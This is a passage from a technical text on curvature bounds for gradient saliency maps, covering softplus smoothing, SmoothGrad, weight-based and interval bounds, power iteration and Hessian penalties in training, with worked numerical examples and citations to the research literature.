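Softplus lies slightly above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is widest at z = 0, where it is 0.69/β. Its first derivative is s = 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is βs(1 − s), which peaks at β/4 when z = 0, so a larger β makes the bend sharper. A network with softplus activations has a continuous Hessian, so every bound of the previous section applies to it.

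Consider a score that consists of one softplus unit, f(x) = softplus(w·x + b), with ‖w‖ = 1 and β = 50. At x the pre-activation is 0.2, and a step of length 0.4 against the direction of w takes it to −0.2. The gradient is sw, where s is the sigmoid of β(w·x + b). It goes from 0.99995w to 0.00005w, a change of almost exactly 1. The Hessian at x has norm 50 × 0.99995 × 0.00005, or about 0.0023, so the first-order estimate of the change is 0.4 × 0.0023 = 0.0009, which is too small by a factor of about 1,100. The guaranteed bound uses the peak of the second derivative, K = 50/4 = 12.5, and is 12.5 × 0.4 = 5.

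The same step with other values of β gives:

| β | Actual change in the map | First-order estimate | Guaranteed bound Kε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 5 |
| 500 | 1.00 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 50 |

As β grows, the peak in the second derivative becomes taller and narrower, but the area under it stays at 1. The estimate goes to zero and the bound goes to infinity, which are their values for ReLU. The actual change approaches the size of the jump.

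A small Hessian at x therefore shows only that x itself is not on a bend. There may still be one half a step away, and in a network with thousands of units some bend is nearly always close. Using the peak value instead overestimates the change, since with β = 50 the second derivative exceeds half its peak on a stretch of only 0.07, out of a path of 0.4. Adding the remainder ½Mε² to the estimate at x worked well for the cubic example but does not help here, because the third derivative of this unit reaches about 240 and the remainder alone is 19. The crude limit 2L = 2 is tighter than both the peak-value bound and the corrected estimate.

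### Why the loss curves when the logits do not

Researchers cannot penalise curvature in a ReLU network using the Hessian of a logit, because it is zero. They can use the Hessian of the training loss instead. For a correctly classified input, this loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted class's probability, and the softmax that turns logits into probabilities is curved even where the logits are linear.

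Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked out this curvature in closed form. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits, p the list of class probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss is W(p − y). Inside a linear region W is constant, so only p changes with the input, and differentiating once more gives

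H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. For the log-probability as the score, the Hessian is the same with the opposite sign. The formula is exact inside a region. It leaves out the spikes at the edges, and Wang and colleagues, who build their training penalty on it, call it an approximation.

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a much smaller matrix with one row and one column per class. With 1,000 classes, Singla and colleagues could decompose the Hessian of a standard ImageNet network in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

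With two classes, where p is the probability of the predicted one and w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two logits, the formula reduces to

H = p(1 − p) · (w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the Hessian of the loss nearly vanishes for a confident prediction, even when many edges lie nearby. A small Hessian may therefore reflect the network's confidence more than the stability of its saliency map.

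The gradient of the loss, −(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂), shrinks along with the Hessian. Relative to its length, it changes at a rate of up to p‖w₁ − w₂‖, which is higher for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. But within a region the gradient always lies along w₁ − w₂, so only its length can change. Singla and colleagues show that something similar holds approximately for many classes when the prediction is confident and the other classes share the remaining probability equally. H is then approximately rank one, and its leading eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. In these cases the formula captures how the map's length changes inside a region, but it omits the edges, where almost all of the change in direction happens.

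### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad smooths the kinks without touching the activations. With unlimited noisy copies of the input, its map is the average of ∇f(x + η) over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in each feature. Wang and colleagues point out that the averaging and the differentiation can change places. The SmoothGrad map of f is thus the plain saliency map of another function, the noise-averaged score

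f_σ(x) = average of f(x + η) = ∫ f(u) q(u − x) du

where q is the Gaussian density. In the integral, x appears only inside q. Differentiating with respect to x therefore never requires a derivative of f, and f_σ is smooth even if f has kinks.

This makes it possible to bound K from the size of the score alone. Suppose |f| is at most F at every input. Take any unit vector v and write Z for v·η/σ, the noise along v in units of σ, which is a standard normal variable. Differentiating q twice gives the curvature of f_σ along v:

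vᵀH_σv = (1/σ²) · average of (Z² − 1) f(x + η)

Wang and colleagues bound the two parts of Z² − 1 separately. The average of Z² is 1, and so is the average of the constant 1, which gives K ≤ 2F/σ². Keeping the parts together is tighter. The average of |Z² − 1| is √(8/(πe)), or about 0.97, and therefore

K ≤ 0.97F/σ².

This constant is the smallest that works for every score with |f| ≤ F, because a score equal to −F in a slab of half-width σ around x and +F outside it attains the bound. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked how a bound that starts from a local property can hold globally. It holds globally because the same derivation applies at every x. It also requires |f| ≤ F everywhere, since Gaussian noise can reach any input.

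Doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter, but a second limit also applies. The slope of f_σ along v is the average of Z·f(x + η), divided by σ. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), so the SmoothGrad map has length at most 0.80F/σ, and two such maps differ by at most 1.60F/σ. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives this slope limit as a lemma for F = 1 and σ = 1. The bound 0.97Fε/σ² exceeds 1.60F/σ when ε is greater than about 1.65σ, so it adds no information beyond that point. With the constant 2 in place of 0.97, this happens at 0.80σ.

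For images, 1.65σ is a small distance. If the score is the class probability, which lies between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ shifts it to the range from −½ to ½ without changing its gradients, so F = ½. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, in the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues preferred, the bound is informative up to ε = 0.25. A change of one grey level in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of 1.5, six times that limit.

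The logit of a ReLU network usually has no finite F, because it keeps growing as the input moves away in some direction. Its gradient is bounded, however. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states that if the gradient is never longer than G, then K is at most G/(2σ) for the SmoothGrad map, whatever the number of features. The constant ½ is too small, because the one-feature score |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has G = 1 and a SmoothGrad map that changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0. The correct constant is √(2/π), about 0.80, which follows from applying the argument for the slope of f_σ to the gradient instead of the score. Once ε exceeds 2.5σ, the corrected bound on the map's change is larger than 2G, the most that two gradients no longer than G can differ.

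These limits all hold for the average over unlimited noise. With n copies and fixed noise, the SmoothGrad map of a ReLU network is still piecewise constant. It has many more jumps than the plain map, each 1/n as large, so K is again infinite on most balls. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed to get within a distance r of the true average grows as (G/r)² · ln d, though far fewer were enough in their experiments. A variance calculation shows that with 50 copies the typical sampling error is at most G/√50, or about 0.14G. Two runs on the same image can therefore produce somewhat different maps.

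### Smoothing before or after training

One can train a network with softplus from the start, or train it with ReLU and switch to softplus only when computing the saliency map. Dombrowski and colleagues took the second approach in 2019 and called it β-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the predictions, and a copy with the same weights but softplus activations produces the map. They found that β around 1 works well.

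For the single unit with pre-activation 0.2, the swap at β = 1 works as intended. The step of 0.4 now changes the map by 0.10 instead of 1, and the guaranteed bound is also 0.10. But the swap also changes the map at x from w to 0.55w. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues asked how one can argue that a map from a network with different activations "is still explaining the original network".

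Strictly speaking, the swapped map is the gradient of a different function from the one that made the prediction. It can still be defended as a summary of how the original network behaves around x. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this for a single ReLU unit, where the swapped map equals the original gradient averaged over noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.8/β and follows the logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian. In the example, 0.55 is the share of noisy copies of x for which the unit is on.

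SmoothGrad has a similar defence that holds for any network. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its expected map consists of the weights of the linear model that best fits the original score, by least squares, on Gaussian samples around x. The map is therefore a valid description of how the original network's score varies across those samples, though not of how it responds to a tiny change at x.

There is no such theorem for swapped activations in deep networks. Dombrowski and colleagues report that the maps look similar to SmoothGrad's. In a pixel-flipping test, which removes pixels in order of importance and measures how the output responds, the swapped maps did better than the plain gradient and about as well as SmoothGrad. This test supports the ranking of the pixels more than the map as a whole. At β = 1, each unit's output can be up to 0.69 too high, and in a deep network these errors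 feed into later layers, so the smoothed copy may differ considerably from the original in its behavior, including its accuracy.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the mismatch the explanation gap and define it as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and the smoothed function, summed over the data. The smoothed function is often only implicit, so they instead measure how much smoothing changes the graininess of the map. On small image networks trained with ReLU, graininess was 0.390 for the plain gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, a gap of 0.104. On networks of the same design trained with softplus at β = 0.9, the plain gradient's graininess was 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's on the ReLU networks. These softplus maps have no gap because they are the true gradients of the networks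 that make the predictions.

The zero holds by definition, so it is not evidence that the softplus networks have better explanations. Graininess is also a crude substitute, because two very different maps can be equally grainy. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a whole path, had a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU networks. Graininess describes how much neighbouring pixels differ within one map, not how far the map moves when the input changes.

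Training with softplus, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in 2020, settles which function the map explains. The same reviewer also doubted this approach, because a network trained with softplus need not have a smaller Hessian than one trained with ReLU, since training may also produce different weights. The doubt is justified in principle. Softplus with β = 10 at z equals one tenth of softplus with β = 1 at 10z, so a network with β = 10 can be converted into one with β = 1 that computes exactly the same function. The conversion multiplies the first layer's weights and all biases except the last layer's by 10, and divides the last layer's weights by 10. The maps and their stability stay the same, so a low β means little unless the weights are also known. In the 2020 experiments, training did not offset the lower β by rescaling the weights. The weight norms stayed much the same across different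 values of β, so the lower β did make the trained networks smoother.

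## Computing a bound for a trained network

Several procedures quantify how far a trained network's saliency map can move within the budget, but their results have three different meanings. The table applies them to the score 0.01·sin(100x) at x = 0 with ε = 0.0314, where the true worst change in the map is 2.

| What the number means | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bound: no input change within the budget moves the map further | Formulas for K based on the weights; interval propagation | Kε = 3.14 |
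| Point estimate: the worst change if the Hessian were the same everywhere as at x | Power iteration | 0 |
| Lower bound: at least one input change within the budget moves the map this far | Explanation attacks; random sampling | 2 or less, depending on the search |

A small guaranteed upper bound proves that the saliency map can change only a little within the region the bound covers. A small lower bound may only mean that the search was poor, and a point estimate can be too high or too low.

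### Bounds from the weights

Consider a network with one hidden layer of softplus units, and let the score be a logit:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · softplus(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Unit j, with pre-activation zⱼ, adds aⱼ · softplus″(zⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ to the Hessian. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4, so for any unit vector v

|vᵀHv| ≤ (β/4) · max|aⱼ| · Σⱼ(wⱼ·v)² ≤ (β/4) · max|aⱼ| · ‖W‖²

where W is the matrix with the wⱼ as its rows. The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it is an upper limit on K for every ball. With β = 10, max|aⱼ| = 0.5 and ‖W‖ = 3, K is at most 2.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 11.25. A budget of ε = 0.1 then allows the map to change by at most 1.125.

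This limit can be exact. Suppose the network has 100 hidden units, each with |aⱼ| = 0.5, and the vectors wⱼ are perpendicular to each other and have length 3. At any input where a unit has zⱼ = 0, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 11.25 or −11.25.

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for any number of layers. Let W₁ to W_L be the weight matrices, and let s₁ and s₂ be the largest absolute values of the activation function's first and second derivatives (for softplus, 1 and β/4). Then

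‖H‖_F ≤ s₂ · Σₘ s₁^(L+m−2) · ‖W₁‖_F² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖_F² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm and m runs from 1 to L. Term m comes from differentiating the activations of layer m twice. A second derivative involves two input features, and each of them reaches layer m through the matrices W₁ to Wₘ, so those norms appear squared. From layer m there is a single route on to the output, so the remaining norms appear once.

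Their network also applies an activation function to its output. A logit has none, so the term m = L drops out, and the other terms lose one factor s₁. With one hidden layer, this leaves

‖H‖_F ≤ (β/4) · ‖W‖_F² · ‖a‖.

This bound has the same form as the earlier formula, but its norms are larger. In the network with 100 perpendicular units, ‖W‖_F is 30 and ‖a‖ is 5, so the bound is 11,250, a thousand times the exact K. Bounding the Frobenius norm of H instead of its spectral norm accounts for at most a factor of 10 of that gap. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what to reduce in training (the weights and β) than for computing a bound.

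Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use spectral norms instead. Their score is the difference between two logits, because they wanted to certify predictions. Their bound is

K ≤ s₂ · Σₘ rₘ² · maxⱼ Sₘⱼ

with m running from 1 to L − 1. Here rₘ is the product of the spectral norms of W₁ to Wₘ, with a factor s₁ for each activation in between. Sₘⱼ limits how strongly unit j of layer m can affect the score, and one obtains it by multiplying the later weight matrices with every entry replaced by its absolute value. With one hidden layer, r₁ is ‖W‖ and S₁ⱼ is |aⱼ|, which gives the formula at the start of this section.

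### Why the products become loose with depth

Singla and Feizi compared their guaranteed bound with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found at any test image, averaged over pairs of classes. Since K must be at least as large as the Hessian at every image, the true value lies between the two. The networks had 1,024 sigmoid units in each hidden layer and classified MNIST digits. Some were trained with a penalty on the guaranteed bound.

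| Weight matrices | Found, no penalty | Guaranteed, no penalty | Found, with penalty | Guaranteed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Without the penalty, the ratio of the two numbers grows with depth, from 10 to about 170 and then to almost 4,000. For the deepest network and a budget of 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the map's change is 34,358, while the test images show only that K is at least 87. With the penalty, the ratio for the deepest network is about 6, and test accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point at each depth.

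The bound is loose mainly because a product of norms is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. These directions rarely coincide in a trained network, and the errors multiply. For a logit of a network with L weight matrices, the longest term in the bound of Dombrowski and colleagues contains 2L − 1 norms. If each norm is twice the actual stretch, that term is 8 times too large with two weight matrices and 128 times too large with four.

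Taking absolute values adds to the error, because a unit that raises the score along one route and lowers it along another then counts as raising it along both. The activations also add error, because softplus has its largest second derivative at z = 0, where its slope is only ½, but the sum combines that second derivative in one term with a slope of 1 in the next.

The formulas also cover every possible input, although the bound only needs to hold inside the ball. With one hidden layer, it is easy to tighten the bound using the largest second derivative each unit can reach within the ball, since the pre-activation of unit j stays within ε‖wⱼ‖ of its value at x. For a unit with β = 10, ‖w‖ = 3 and z = 1, a budget of 0.1 keeps z between 0.7 and 1.3, where the second derivative is at most 0.009, compared with 2.5 over all inputs. Singla and Feizi tried such local bounds on a sigmoid network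 with one hidden layer and ordinary training, and the average distance within which they could guarantee the prediction rose from 0.50 to 0.58. A straightforward extension to deeper networks brought no significant improvement.

### Tighter recursions and larger networks

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build up the bound one layer at a time. If h(x) = f(g(x)), and L and K with subscripts are the constants of each function, then

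K_h ≤ L_f · K_g + K_f · L_g².

By the chain rule, the derivative of h is the derivative of f at g(x) times the derivative of g. A step in x changes the derivative of g by up to K_g times the step's length, and multiplying by the derivative of f scales this change by up to L_f. The same step moves g(x) by up to L_g times the step's length, which changes the derivative of f by up to K_f · L_g times the step's length. Multiplying this change by the derivative of g gives the second factor of L_g.

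They also avoid some of the looseness that comes from bounding the slopes. If an activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, subtracting half its input, z/2, leaves a remainder with slopes between −½ and ½. The subtracted parts are linear, so the weight matrices of successive layers can be multiplied before taking a norm. Any cancellation between layers then reduces the bound. Only the remainders need a product of separate norms.

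With one hidden layer, their refined bound is

K ≤ (β/4) · ‖Wᵀdiag(a)‖ · ‖W‖

where diag(a) is the matrix with the output weights on its diagonal. It is never larger than the formula with max|aⱼ|, and for the 100 perpendicular units it gives the exact 11.25. The derivation needs no second derivatives, so it also covers activations whose slope is continuous but has a kink.

Another improvement is the anchored constant, which sets one of the two inputs in the definition of K to x. This is enough for saliency maps, because the question is how far the map moves from its value at x. The function tanh, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its constant anchored at 2 is less than 0.582, because tanh is steepest near 0, some distance from 2. On MNIST networks of various depths, Entesari and colleagues found that anchoring made the bounds considerably smaller.

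Their largest network had 4 million parameters in six fully connected layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. After training with a penalty on the bound, it classified 62.1% of the test images correctly, and they could certify its prediction for 52.1% against every change with a Euclidean norm of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. Ordinary training gave about the same accuracy, but they could then certify none of the images. The penalty reduced accuracy much more for a convolutional network with 0.7 million parameters, from 80.0% to 61.2%.

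These certificates concern the prediction. The same K also limits the change in the map, but a useful guarantee for the map requires a smaller K or a smaller budget than one for the prediction. Suppose the predicted class leads another by 1 in its logit, the map is the gradient of this lead and has length 2, and K for the lead is 11.25. The other class cannot overtake while 2ε + ½ × 11.25ε² is less than 1, which holds up to a distance of about 0.28. But at a distance of only 0.18, Kε reaches 2, the length of the map, and the bound no longer rules out the map shrinking to zero.

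A formula designed as a training penalty is not always a valid bound. In *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022) bound the whole network's curvature by a sum over layers, in which each layer's own curvature is multiplied by the slopes of the layers. The proof in their appendix has an extra factor for the width of each layer. The main text omits these factors because they only want to minimise the sum, but a guaranteed bound has to include them.

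### Passing intervals through the network

For ReLU networks, K is infinite on most balls, so no formula for K can give a useful bound there. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) tracks ranges of values through the network instead of rates of change. It lets each feature change separately by up to ε, so feature i starts as the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. The method then has three steps.

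1. In the forward pass, compute the lowest and highest pre-activation of every unit. For the highest value, take the upper end of each incoming interval where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative.
2. Convert each pre-activation interval into an interval for the unit's slope. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its interval is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and anything from 0 to 1 if the interval contains zero.
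3. In the backward pass, multiply the slopes and weights from the output back to the input, keeping the lowest and highest possible product at each step.

The result is an interval for every entry of the map. Together the intervals form a box that contains every map an attacker can produce. Computing them requires about as much computation as four forward passes.

In the two-unit ReLU network from the previous section, with w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71), only the second unit is on at the input (1, −2). If each feature may change by 0.1, the first pre-activation stays between −0.85 and −0.57 and the second between 1.98 and 2.26. Neither unit can switch, so the box is a single point, and the map provably stays at (0.71, −0.71). If each feature may change by 0.6, the first interval runs from −1.56 to 0.14. The slope of the first unit is now between 0 and 1, and the box runs from 0.71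 to 1.41 for the first feature and from −0.71 to 0 for the second. Its farthest corner, (1.41, 0), is the map with both units on, so the guarantee is exact here too.

Intervals become loose because they do not record which quantities vary together. If two ReLU units have the same weights w and feed into the score with opposite signs, they cancel exactly, and the map is always zero. But if their shared pre-activation interval contains zero, the method lets each unit's slope vary independently between 0 and 1, so the box runs from −w to w. In a deep network, these errors accumulate across layers during the forward pass and then the backward pass. Exact methods based on integer programming exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially.

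Wicker and colleagues use the box for two kinds of certificate. The first covers an attacker who wants to produce a particular map. They find the point of the box closest to that map, which they can do one entry at a time, and if that point is too far away, no attack can succeed. The second covers an attacker who just wants to change the map. They find the point of the box farthest from the original map and check that it is close enough.

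The same calculation can cover small changes to the weights if each weight has an interval, as each input does. This addresses a limited form of the model manipulation that K does not cover. The calculation must then multiply two intervals, and the rule Wicker and colleagues use for this is valid but not always tight. They describe it as exact unless one of the intervals is centred at zero, but for the intervals from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, it gives a product between 0 and 12, when the true minimum is 2.

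### Training for a certificate

The widths of the final intervals are differentiable with respect to the weights, so Wicker and colleagues add the sum of the widths to the training loss. If this sum is zero for a training input, the network's map is constant throughout the box around that input. In a two-dimensional example, raising the training budget far enough made the classifier linear.

The experiments used two financial datasets (Adult and German Credit), the MNIST digits, and three datasets of small medical images. The saliency map was the gradient of the loss. For the financial data, the attacker tried to push a protected feature, gender, into the five most important features. Only the networks trained with interval widths received nontrivial certificates, and this training did not reduce accuracy.

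For the images, the attacker tried to move the map into one of the corners, using twenty different target maps. On MNIST, every increase of 0.01 in the training budget reduced test accuracy by about 2%. The medical networks used a training budget of 0.01 per pixel value, and Wicker and colleagues tested them at 0.025. For a grey 28 × 28 image, a budget of 0.025 allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.7.

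Accuracy fell by 3% on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), 5% on skin images (DermaMNIST) and 20% on blood cells (BloodMNIST). The share of images with a certificate rose from 0 to 73% on one of the colour datasets, probably BloodMNIST. The figure's caption names DermaMNIST but also lists an accuracy loss of 20%, which matches BloodMNIST.

For fully connected MNIST networks, Wicker and colleagues could certify that no image has a map close to any of the twenty corner targets, but this does not show that the map of a given digit is stable. In the tests without a target, they compared the length of the farthest map in the box with the length of the original and, judging by eye, set the threshold for a successful attack at a ratio of 2. A map with every sign reversed would not count as a successful attack under this test, because its ratio is 1.

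The network with ordinary training resisted the attacks on the chest X-rays well, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify it. Either its maps are stable and the intervals are too loose to show it, or a stronger attack would succeed. The average interval width on this dataset was 10.2 with ordinary training and 0.026 with training for certified predictions. Their method reduced it by roughly another factor of 100. These widths are absolute, so part of the reduction may come from smaller gradients rather than more stable ones.

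The method scaled to convolutional networks with somewhat more than half a million parameters. It does not handle two common kinds of layer, pooling and batch normalisation. For a network as large as VGG16, a standard image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the intervals become too wide to certify anything.

Randomised smoothing can deal with larger networks because it never looks inside them. Just as SmoothGrad has a limit on K that does not depend on the weights, averaging over noise can give guarantees for other attribution methods. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, convert each map into a mask that marks the most important pixels and compute the mask for many noisy copies of the image. If a pixel has the same label in a share p of the copies, with p above ½, then its majority label cannot change within a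 Euclidean distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 give a distance of 0.32. Since p comes from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

Anani and colleagues applied this to twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, which are far larger than the models the interval method can certify. But the guarantee covers the majority mask, not the saliency map of the original network at x, and it does not limit how much the map's values can change.

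### Power iteration at one input

For a large network without special training, researchers usually have to settle for the Hessian at x. The matrix is usually too large to store, but one can compute its spectral norm without writing it down. The key is the Hessian-vector product:

Hv = ∇(v·∇f(x))

The first backward pass computes the gradient, whose inner product with a fixed vector v is a single number. A second backward pass differentiates that number with respect to the input. The whole calculation takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one saliency map, whatever the number of pixels.

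Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v, computes Hv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue gradually dominates. The length of Hv before rescaling converges to the spectral norm. For the matrix H = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] and the starting vector (1, 0), the lengths are 3.16, 3.69, 3.91 and 3.98, approaching the true value of 4. Convergence is slow if several eigenvalues are almost equally large. If the two largest have opposite signs and equal size, v may never settle, but the length of Hv still converges to the spectral norm.

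At every step, the length of Hv is at most ‖H(x)‖, which is at most K. Stopping early therefore underestimates ‖H(x)‖, which is itself only a lower bound on K. Multiplying ‖H(x)‖ by ε gives the first-order estimate of how far the saliency map can change, which is zero for the logit of a ReLU network.

Some methods described as upper bounds do not guarantee one. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) maximises the change in an attribution over input perturbations of limited size that leave the label unchanged. It measures the change by Euclidean or cosine distance, and the perturbation by the Euclidean or maximum norm. The solution uses a first-order Taylor expansion and estimated gradients of the attribution. For the plain gradient, with a Euclidean limit of ε on the perturbation and no condition on the label, it reduces to ε‖H(x)‖. The paper's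 experiments support the result as a practical guide, but the method does not bound the Taylor remainder, so the true change could be larger.

### Lower bounds from searching

Several common measures of stability are defined as a maximum over the ball but computed by search. Write φ(x) for the map that an attribution method produces. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use the local Lipschitz estimate

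max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over all y in the ball.

For the gradient, this is the anchored version of K. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator and call the result maximum sensitivity:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y in the ball.

For the sine score at x = 0, the local Lipschitz estimate is about 72 and the maximum sensitivity is 2. The difference matters most for ReLU networks. If the map jumps by 1 at an edge very close to x, the Lipschitz ratio can be very large because it divides the jump by a tiny distance, while the maximum sensitivity is still about 1. Yeh and colleagues preferred maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite in such cases.

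Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new input. Yeh and colleagues estimated maximum sensitivity from random samples, which is simple but can miss the worst direction almost completely when the input has many features.

To see why, suppose the Hessian is roughly constant and has one dominant eigenvalue λ. A step of length ε in a random direction changes the map by about ε|λ| times the cosine of the angle between the step and the dominant eigenvector. In d dimensions this cosine is typically about 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the cosine is about 0.018, and a typical random step produces less than 2% of the largest possible change. The best of 1,000 random steps reaches about 6%, the best of a million reaches about 9%, and only about one step in 30 million reaches 10%.

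Sampling does better if many eigenvalues are large. In general, the root-mean-square change for a random step of length ε is

ε‖H‖_F/√d

while the worst change is ε‖H‖. If all eigenvalues have the same absolute value, the two are equal, and every direction is as bad as any other. Random noise is therefore a fair test of everyday disturbances, but a poor test of what an attacker can do. Dombrowski and colleagues evaluated their networks in 2020 by adding random noise, so their results describe typical changes in the map instead of the worst ones.

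Huang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm for directed search in *SAFARI*. It keeps a population of perturbed inputs, selects those whose maps differ most from the original map while the prediction stays the same, and combines and mutates them. It needs the model's outputs and maps but no second derivatives, so it also works for ReLU networks.

They also use subset simulation to estimate how likely a random input change is to alter the map beyond a chosen threshold. Plain sampling would need far too many samples when this probability is tiny. Subset simulation instead sets a series of rising thresholds and estimates the chance of passing each one among the samples that passed the one before. For example, six stages with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a million, though none of the stages involves a rare event.

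Khan, Hill and colleagues also use a probability in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2024). The astuteness of an explanation method is the probability that two random inputs x and y no further apart than r satisfy

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ λ‖x − y‖

where λ is now a constant that the user chooses. An astuteness close to 1 says little about attacks. In the CIFAR-10 example with one dominant eigenvalue, setting λ to a tenth of the true K would give an astuteness of about 0.99999997, yet a step along the dominant eigenvector would change the map ten times as much as the inequality allows.

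## Training with a Hessian penalty

The Hessian-vector product, which measures the curvature of a finished network, can also help to reduce it during training. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues add the squared Hessian norm at each training input to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖_F²

The sum runs over the training inputs, and ζ is the penalty weight. H is the Hessian of the predicted class's output, which is a logit in their network. A larger ζ makes saliency maps change more slowly around the training inputs, but worsens the fit to the labels.

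Computing this penalty exactly takes too much computation for images. Each row of H requires its own backward pass, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values requires 3,072 passes. One epoch over the 50,000 training images would take about 154 million passes, and training runs for many epochs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels requires 150,528 passes. Training must also differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights.

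### Estimating the norm with a random vector

The way around this is to multiply H by a random vector v whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry i of Hv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvⱼ over all j, so

‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ HᵢⱼHᵢₖvⱼvₖ.

The average of vⱼvₖ is 1 if j and k are the same and 0 otherwise. Only the terms with j = k survive the averaging, which leaves

average of ‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖_F².

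Take H = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] and let each entry of v be 1 or −1 with equal probability. For v = (1, 1), Hv is (4, 4), with squared length 32. For v = (1, −1), Hv is (2, −2), with squared length 8. The other two possible vectors are the negatives of these and give the same values. The mean squared length is therefore 20, which equals the sum of the squared entries of H, 9 + 1 + 1 + 9. Averaging the lengths without squaring them does not give the Frobenius norm, because the lengths are 5.66 and 2.83, with a mean of 4.24, whereas the norm is 4.47.

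One training step then works as follows:

1. Run the network forward and compute the classification loss and the score f(x).
2. Run a backward pass to get the saliency map ∇f(x), in a form that the software can differentiate again.
3. Draw v and run a second backward pass to get the Hessian-vector product Hv.
4. Add ζ‖Hv‖² to the loss, run a last backward pass and update the weights.

Ordinary training needs only the last backward pass, which is longer here because it also goes back through the other two. The computation per image is therefore a small multiple of that in ordinary training, regardless of the number of pixels.

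A single random vector v can give a poor estimate of the squared norm of H. If H has one dominant eigenvalue and v is Gaussian, the standard deviation of ‖Hv‖² is 1.4 times its mean. Dombrowski and colleagues measured a relative error of only 6% with one vector per image, so they used one in training. An error that small suggests that the curvature of their networks was spread over roughly a hundred directions or more. However the curvature is spread, the estimate is right on average, and the errors partly cancel over a batch of images.

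### The origin in robust prediction

The penalty comes from work on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. The standard defence, adversarial training, is to train the network on such inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the Hessian of the training loss at 100 random test images before and after adversarial fine-tuning, and found that its eigenvalues became much smaller. To test whether low curvature caused the robustness or was a by-product, they trained for low curvature directly.

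They had a theoretical reason to expect an effect. Suppose the loss at x has a gradient of length 1 and must rise by 1 before the prediction changes. If the loss has no curvature, the input change must have a length of at least 1. If the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4, their formula, which assumes that the loss is quadratic near x, gives a minimum length of 0.5.

Their penalty replaces the Hessian-vector product with the difference between two gradients:

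‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

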